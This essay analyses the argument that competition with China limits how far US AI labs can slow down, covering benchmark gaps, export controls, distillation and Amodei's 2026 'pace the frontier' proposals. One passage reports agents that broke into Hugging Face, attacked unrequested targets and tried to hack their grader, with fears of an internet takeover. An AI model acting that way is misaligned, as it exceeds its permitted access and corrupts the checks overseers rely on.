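A small difference in scores can mean a long delay. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, only 6% below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But it also scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, released that April, although the margins of error overlap. By that measure DeepSeek was about eight months behind. The delay matters more to the China argument than the difference in scores, because it limits how long American labs could pause without losing first place.

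Chinese labs continued to improve in 2026. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and let anyone download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 ranked third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. On 35 tests that Moonshot chose, K3 beat OpenAI's model on 19 and Anthropic's on 12.

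Epoch also found that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so this suggests a fairly small gap between the countries but does not measure it. All of these comparisons may understate the American lead because they leave out models that labs have not released publicly. For example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026.

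The gap in compute is much larger. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if America tightened the controls. Anthropic chose these figures to support stricter controls, and the Huawei projection compares what two companies make, not what the two countries' labs can use.

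The difference in production does show why chip sales matter. If Nvidia sold China 4% of the computing power it produces, it would supply as much as Huawei does. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a much better chip than those it had previously been allowed to export. Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing had made the missile casings.

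Chinese labs have other ways to get compute. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That sum would buy at most 125,000 chips at the roughly $20,000 per chip implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek, which is a serious leak but far short of the millions he thought China would need. Renting may be a bigger problem. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover chip sales, not remote access.

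Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, can partly make up for a lack of compute. Anthropic says Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It is unclear how much of their progress this explains. Anthropic says distillation, evasion of chip controls and Chinese talent have kept these labs close to American ones, but it is not a neutral judge because it is one of the companies being copied. DeepSeek also made real advances, and Amodei has praised its engineering.

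If distillation is as important as Anthropic says, Amodei's claim that China "would simply keep going" is weaker, because an American pause would leave Chinese labs without new models to copy. In a related argument in Lawfare (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson say that AI knowledge is "leaky" and that the competition has no finish line.

So far the controls seem to have limited China's compute more than they have increased the American lead in models. Amodei expected the gap in computing clusters to grow greatly after DeepSeek's early success, and Anthropic says it is growing. But in 2026 Chinese models were still only months behind. Supporters of the controls can reply that the lead in models would have disappeared without them, and executives at leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. Even so, a lead of 12 to 24 months is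 still only Anthropic's hope, and policymakers cannot yet count on having it.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, which does not necessarily mean it wants superintelligence. Its main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would need.

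Spending figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu AI, one of the better-known Chinese labs, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to a Stanford figure reported by Caixin Global (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that neither China's public statements nor its investments showed that it was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added that countries in a real race would be unlikely to give away their best models. Anthropic says that Chinese labs are now keeping more of their best work private, but Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows that not all of them are.

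Chinese lab leaders are more ambitious than the government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The state has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and the military is buying commercial models to coordinate drones. This spending could help Chinese companies build superintelligence even if the government has not set out to do so.

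Low spending may also reflect a lack of chips more than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that China's focus on applications suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. According to Transformer, she also thinks that betting everything on compute would make little sense for labs with so few advanced chips. With more chips, they might choose differently. Amodei could therefore cite China's low spending as proof that the controls are working, and his critics could cite it as proof that China never wanted to race.

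Beijing has also proposed international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published an action plan for global AI governance. Chinese leaders may want to avoid losing control of AI as much as anyone does. They may also want rules that restrain the leading country and give China, which is in second place, more influence abroad. A country does not need selfless motives to keep an agreement that serves its interests.

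The evidence fits a government that wants a strong AI industry better than one that is staking everything on superintelligence, which counts against the claim that China is already in an all-out race. But Chinese labs are close enough to the frontier that Beijing could quickly become a serious competitor if it changed its mind. It would be more likely to do so if it came to believe that America was about to gain decisive power.

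### The charge of rationalization

Critics of the China argument suspect that companies believe it because it is useful to them. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models, paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

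OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan show how many purposes the argument can serve. In its submission to the White House on 13 March, OpenAI (2025) warned that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every policy proposal. Fortune (2025) contrasted the document with Altman's many earlier requests for regulation.

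One of OpenAI's requests was for relief from state laws. States had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI said China would benefit because such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wanted companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, including any like SB 1047. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said avoiding state rules should be "part of the incentive" for taking part, as reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025).

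Fifty sets of state rules could waste a lot of time, and a single federal standard might be safer and faster. But OpenAI asked for a voluntary programme in place of binding state laws. To justify that by competition with China, OpenAI would need to show that complying with the state laws would use up a significant part of the US lead. A few weeks of safety testing would not use up that much, and having time for such tests is one of the best reasons to want a lead.

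OpenAI also asked the government to protect its right to train models on copyrighted work, because Chinese developers would probably use the same material whatever the law said. This is a stronger argument, since losing access to data could make American models worse without protecting authors from Chinese labs. But it doesn't justify giving American companies the work for free, because Congress could guarantee them access and require them to pay for it.

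Other companies use competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says that America must keep its best chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells those chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company's view of the national interest matches its commercial interest. Anthropic does not sell chips, and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

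A more serious charge is that the argument could make itself true. Hanania had raised this worry about Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop it with a simple game. They begin with the usual case for racing, a prisoner's dilemma, and then lower the payoffs, because a race increases the risk of catastrophe and the winner might not gain decisive power after all:

| | China holds back | China races |
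|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **America races** | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are America's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter. With these payoffs, racing still never leaves America worse off than holding back, and it leaves America better off if China races too. The case for restraint therefore depends on how America's choice affects China's. If China were certain to race whenever America did, holding back would be better only if it reduced the chance of China racing to below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think holding back would reduce that chance substantially, since a country that sees its rival racing may conclude that it has no alternative. They take no position on what America should do if China were certain to race regardless.

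The China argument may still be correct, since a company can profit from a true belief, and Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, including their subsidiaries abroad, and it says cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. This is good evidence that its concern about China is more than a sales pitch. But turning away Chinese customers did not require Anthropic to build AI more slowly, so it is much weaker evidence about whether the company would accept a delay that helped its American rivals.

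## Since mid-2026: slowing down only as far as the lead over China allows

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down. He still believed that a Chinese lead would be a disaster, but he now treated that risk as a limit on how far to slow down rather than a reason not to.

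### The calls for a slowdown

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post about how much of its AI development it was handing over to AI systems. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the company's view that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described this as a call for labs to slow down or pause, though Anthropic had asked only for the option. It also noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before the post, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

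On 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. The blogger Simon Willison gives the number of signatures as 1,324 and lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories treated verification as something governments could pay people to work on, which is relevant to the premise that nobody can verify a joint slowdown.

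The letter offered little evidence. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the letter's three claims: that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good response. IFP found real support for the first claim. The length of the software tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every seven months, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation of their research by 2028. The other two claims rested more on qualitative arguments.

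Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon said researchers at the labs can see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. That competitor could as easily be American as Chinese. Coxon also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

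### Amodei's plan and its limit

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He added that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

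The incident is better public evidence than the speed-up. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August. Amodei may be right about the speed-up, since he can see unreleased models that outside testers cannot, but outsiders had little way to check.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

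1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors who work alongside their staff in this way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
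3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because slowing more could let Chinese projects pull ahead. Amodei expected those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies were preventing. He thought that even if the projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

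This is a large concession, because Amodei's new reasoning implies that a country nine months ahead could take up to nine months longer and still not fall behind. Anyone who accepts the limit has to explain why American labs should not use at least some of that time.

But the lead is too short for what Amodei wants. In his November sequel, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that American labs were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if the United States gave up its whole lead, it would gain at most one extra year. To get two, it would also have to slow China down or reach an agreement.

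Slowing China would give American labs more time for safety work before they lose their lead. Suppose, for illustration, that China is nine months behind and both countries are progressing at the same speed. If American labs drop to two-thirds of that speed, China catches up after 27 months, and the Americans gain nine months for safety work. If export controls and better security also slow China by a sixth, China takes 54 months to catch up, and the Americans gain 18 months. Export controls therefore matter more to Amodei's new position than they did when he opposed slowing down.

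Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly said they agreed with him, as CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reports. Demis Hassabis, by then the former head of Google DeepMind, had already suggested that he would support managing the pace of development, according to IFP. Executives who all say they would rather slow down cannot easily justify racing by blaming each other's eagerness, but their statements did not bind any of their companies to slow down.

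### Can America afford it?

The Trump administration put winning first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and Amodei cited him in support of the limit. Trump posted repeatedly that week about winning the AI race, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. If American labs stay within Amodei's limit, they do not give China first place, but they lose their margin for error, and nobody can measure the lead to within a month.

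Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, so a few months' lead in research is the wrong thing to measure. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. American labs could therefore give up some of their lead to work on safety and still expect to match China's speed with a fraction of their compute. Even if the two countries' models stayed equally good, America could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

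He also argues that pacing might not slow development much overall. OpenAI had lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these. It would also give labs time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise end the lead suddenly by stealing them.

If Parrack is right, Amodei's limit is too strict, because a country with far more compute can regain its lead after a rival catches up. The main weakness of the argument is that American compute is divided among several competing companies. If China pooled all of its compute and the American total were split equally among four labs, the 9-to-1 American advantage would shrink to 2.25 to 1 for each lab. The advantage also depends on export controls continuing to work.

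The historian Hal Brands argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead if it secures Chinese restraint. That condition is the hardest part of the plan. China's commerce ministry saw the proposal as a bid for hegemony. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei's third step is to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The ministry's reaction is understandable, because China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States kept trying to hold it back.

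### A lead in what?

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, or uses AI in more of its factories and hospitals. A country whose model scores high on a benchmark still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones. Bauschard would look for specific gaps, such as a Chinese ability to carry out cyberattacks that American systems could not detect or counter.

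This vagueness matters more now that the lead is supposed to determine how long a slowdown can last. A country six months behind on a benchmark might be several years behind in military use, or at no disadvantage at all. A government that wanted to apply Amodei's limit would have to decide which lead it had to keep, and it might find that slowing the most dangerous research left that lead unchanged.

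Bauschard also asks why a superintelligence would obey its owner. He accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will remain an obedient tool of the state. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei considers both that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that they might keep control and use it to dominate others. His weaker assumption is that American companies are successfully preventing a loss of control. Three days before the essay, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

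### Is a slowdown within the lead enough?

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It should restart only if China seems determined to race anyway, and then go as slowly as it can without losing.

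Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The two men therefore disagree about how hard alignment is as well as about China. America's lead might be just long enough to solve alignment if that takes one more year of work. If it takes ten, slowing down only as far as the lead allows keeps America ahead of China but means building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.

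### What the two governments have agreed

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue, named with Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, to discuss the technology's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue would next meet by November. The two countries also agreed to create a channel for communicating about serious incidents, though it was not clear what would count as one or what each side would have to tell the other.

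It is unclear whether the dialogue met on schedule or produced anything. The summit shows that Beijing will discuss the subject with Washington, but the announced terms placed no limit on what either country could build. A hotline can help contain an accident, even during a race.

An agreement to slow down would need verification methods that are not yet finished. IFP recommends that the US government and industry build prototypes, test them on AI hardware and construct one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. Outside evaluators like those in Amodei's first step could help, but China would have to let them into its labs, and America would have to let in people China trusted.

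The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further than pacing. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, drafted this treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computation used to train a model, ban research towards superintelligence, track AI chips, and check how their owners used them. People could keep using existing AI. Lifland lists this treaty as one of two possible models for a deal.

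The treaty's drafters admit that the political will for it does not exist, and that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. If better algorithms let people train dangerous models with fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. The treaty would also delay any medicines and other benefits that more capable models might bring, and its ban on research would require governments to monitor scientists as well as data centres. These drawbacks are much greater than those of a short slowdown, and whether they are worth accepting depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone if companies build it soon.

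### What Anthropic did

According to a November report, Anthropic was developing models twice as fast as a year earlier. Its shares began trading on 19 November. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while winning the race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A coordinated slowdown could help the leading company keep its position. Unilateral steps are a better test of its sincerity because it would lose much more by slowing down alone.

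Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. Yang Liang (2026) reports on the Chinese news site DoNews that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety, alignment and monitoring. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait before such research use, initially 60 to 90 days.

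Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. "Full automation" here means an AI that can take over AI research completely, and the estimates are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
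| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was a pause at all, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training. Another replied that reassigning researchers was a real sacrifice.

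None of these voluntary steps comes close to using up a lead of 6 to 12 months, so competition with China cannot explain why Anthropic did not slow down more, at least by Amodei's own figures. He gave a different explanation when he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition from other American companies was the main limit on Anthropic, and the US government could restrain those companies without asking China for anything.

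Another reason Amodei gives for staying near the front is that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract employees and customers. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to copy its precautions, which he considers woefully inadequate, but also to race to superintelligence. He agrees with Amodei that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable safety measures.

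### The post of 6 December

A week later, Amodei restated his position in a post on X. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but both should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he believes such a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two.

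He thought a global slowdown was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own labs, while chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation held China back enough to allow this. The two sides might also agree to ban the most horrific military uses of AI. He also expected China to slow itself down a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. Max Tegmark had made a similar point in 2024. This expectation fits poorly with Amodei's claim in January that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". The more China restrains itself, the more time American labs can take.

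Amodei called the chances of a global pause "very low", especially one that lasts, but said "we should try". He means negotiating while American labs keep working, which would sacrifice little, so even a small chance of success justifies it. Under Lifland's plan to pause first, America would lose some of its lead if the talks failed, but China would have a reason to believe the offer was genuine.
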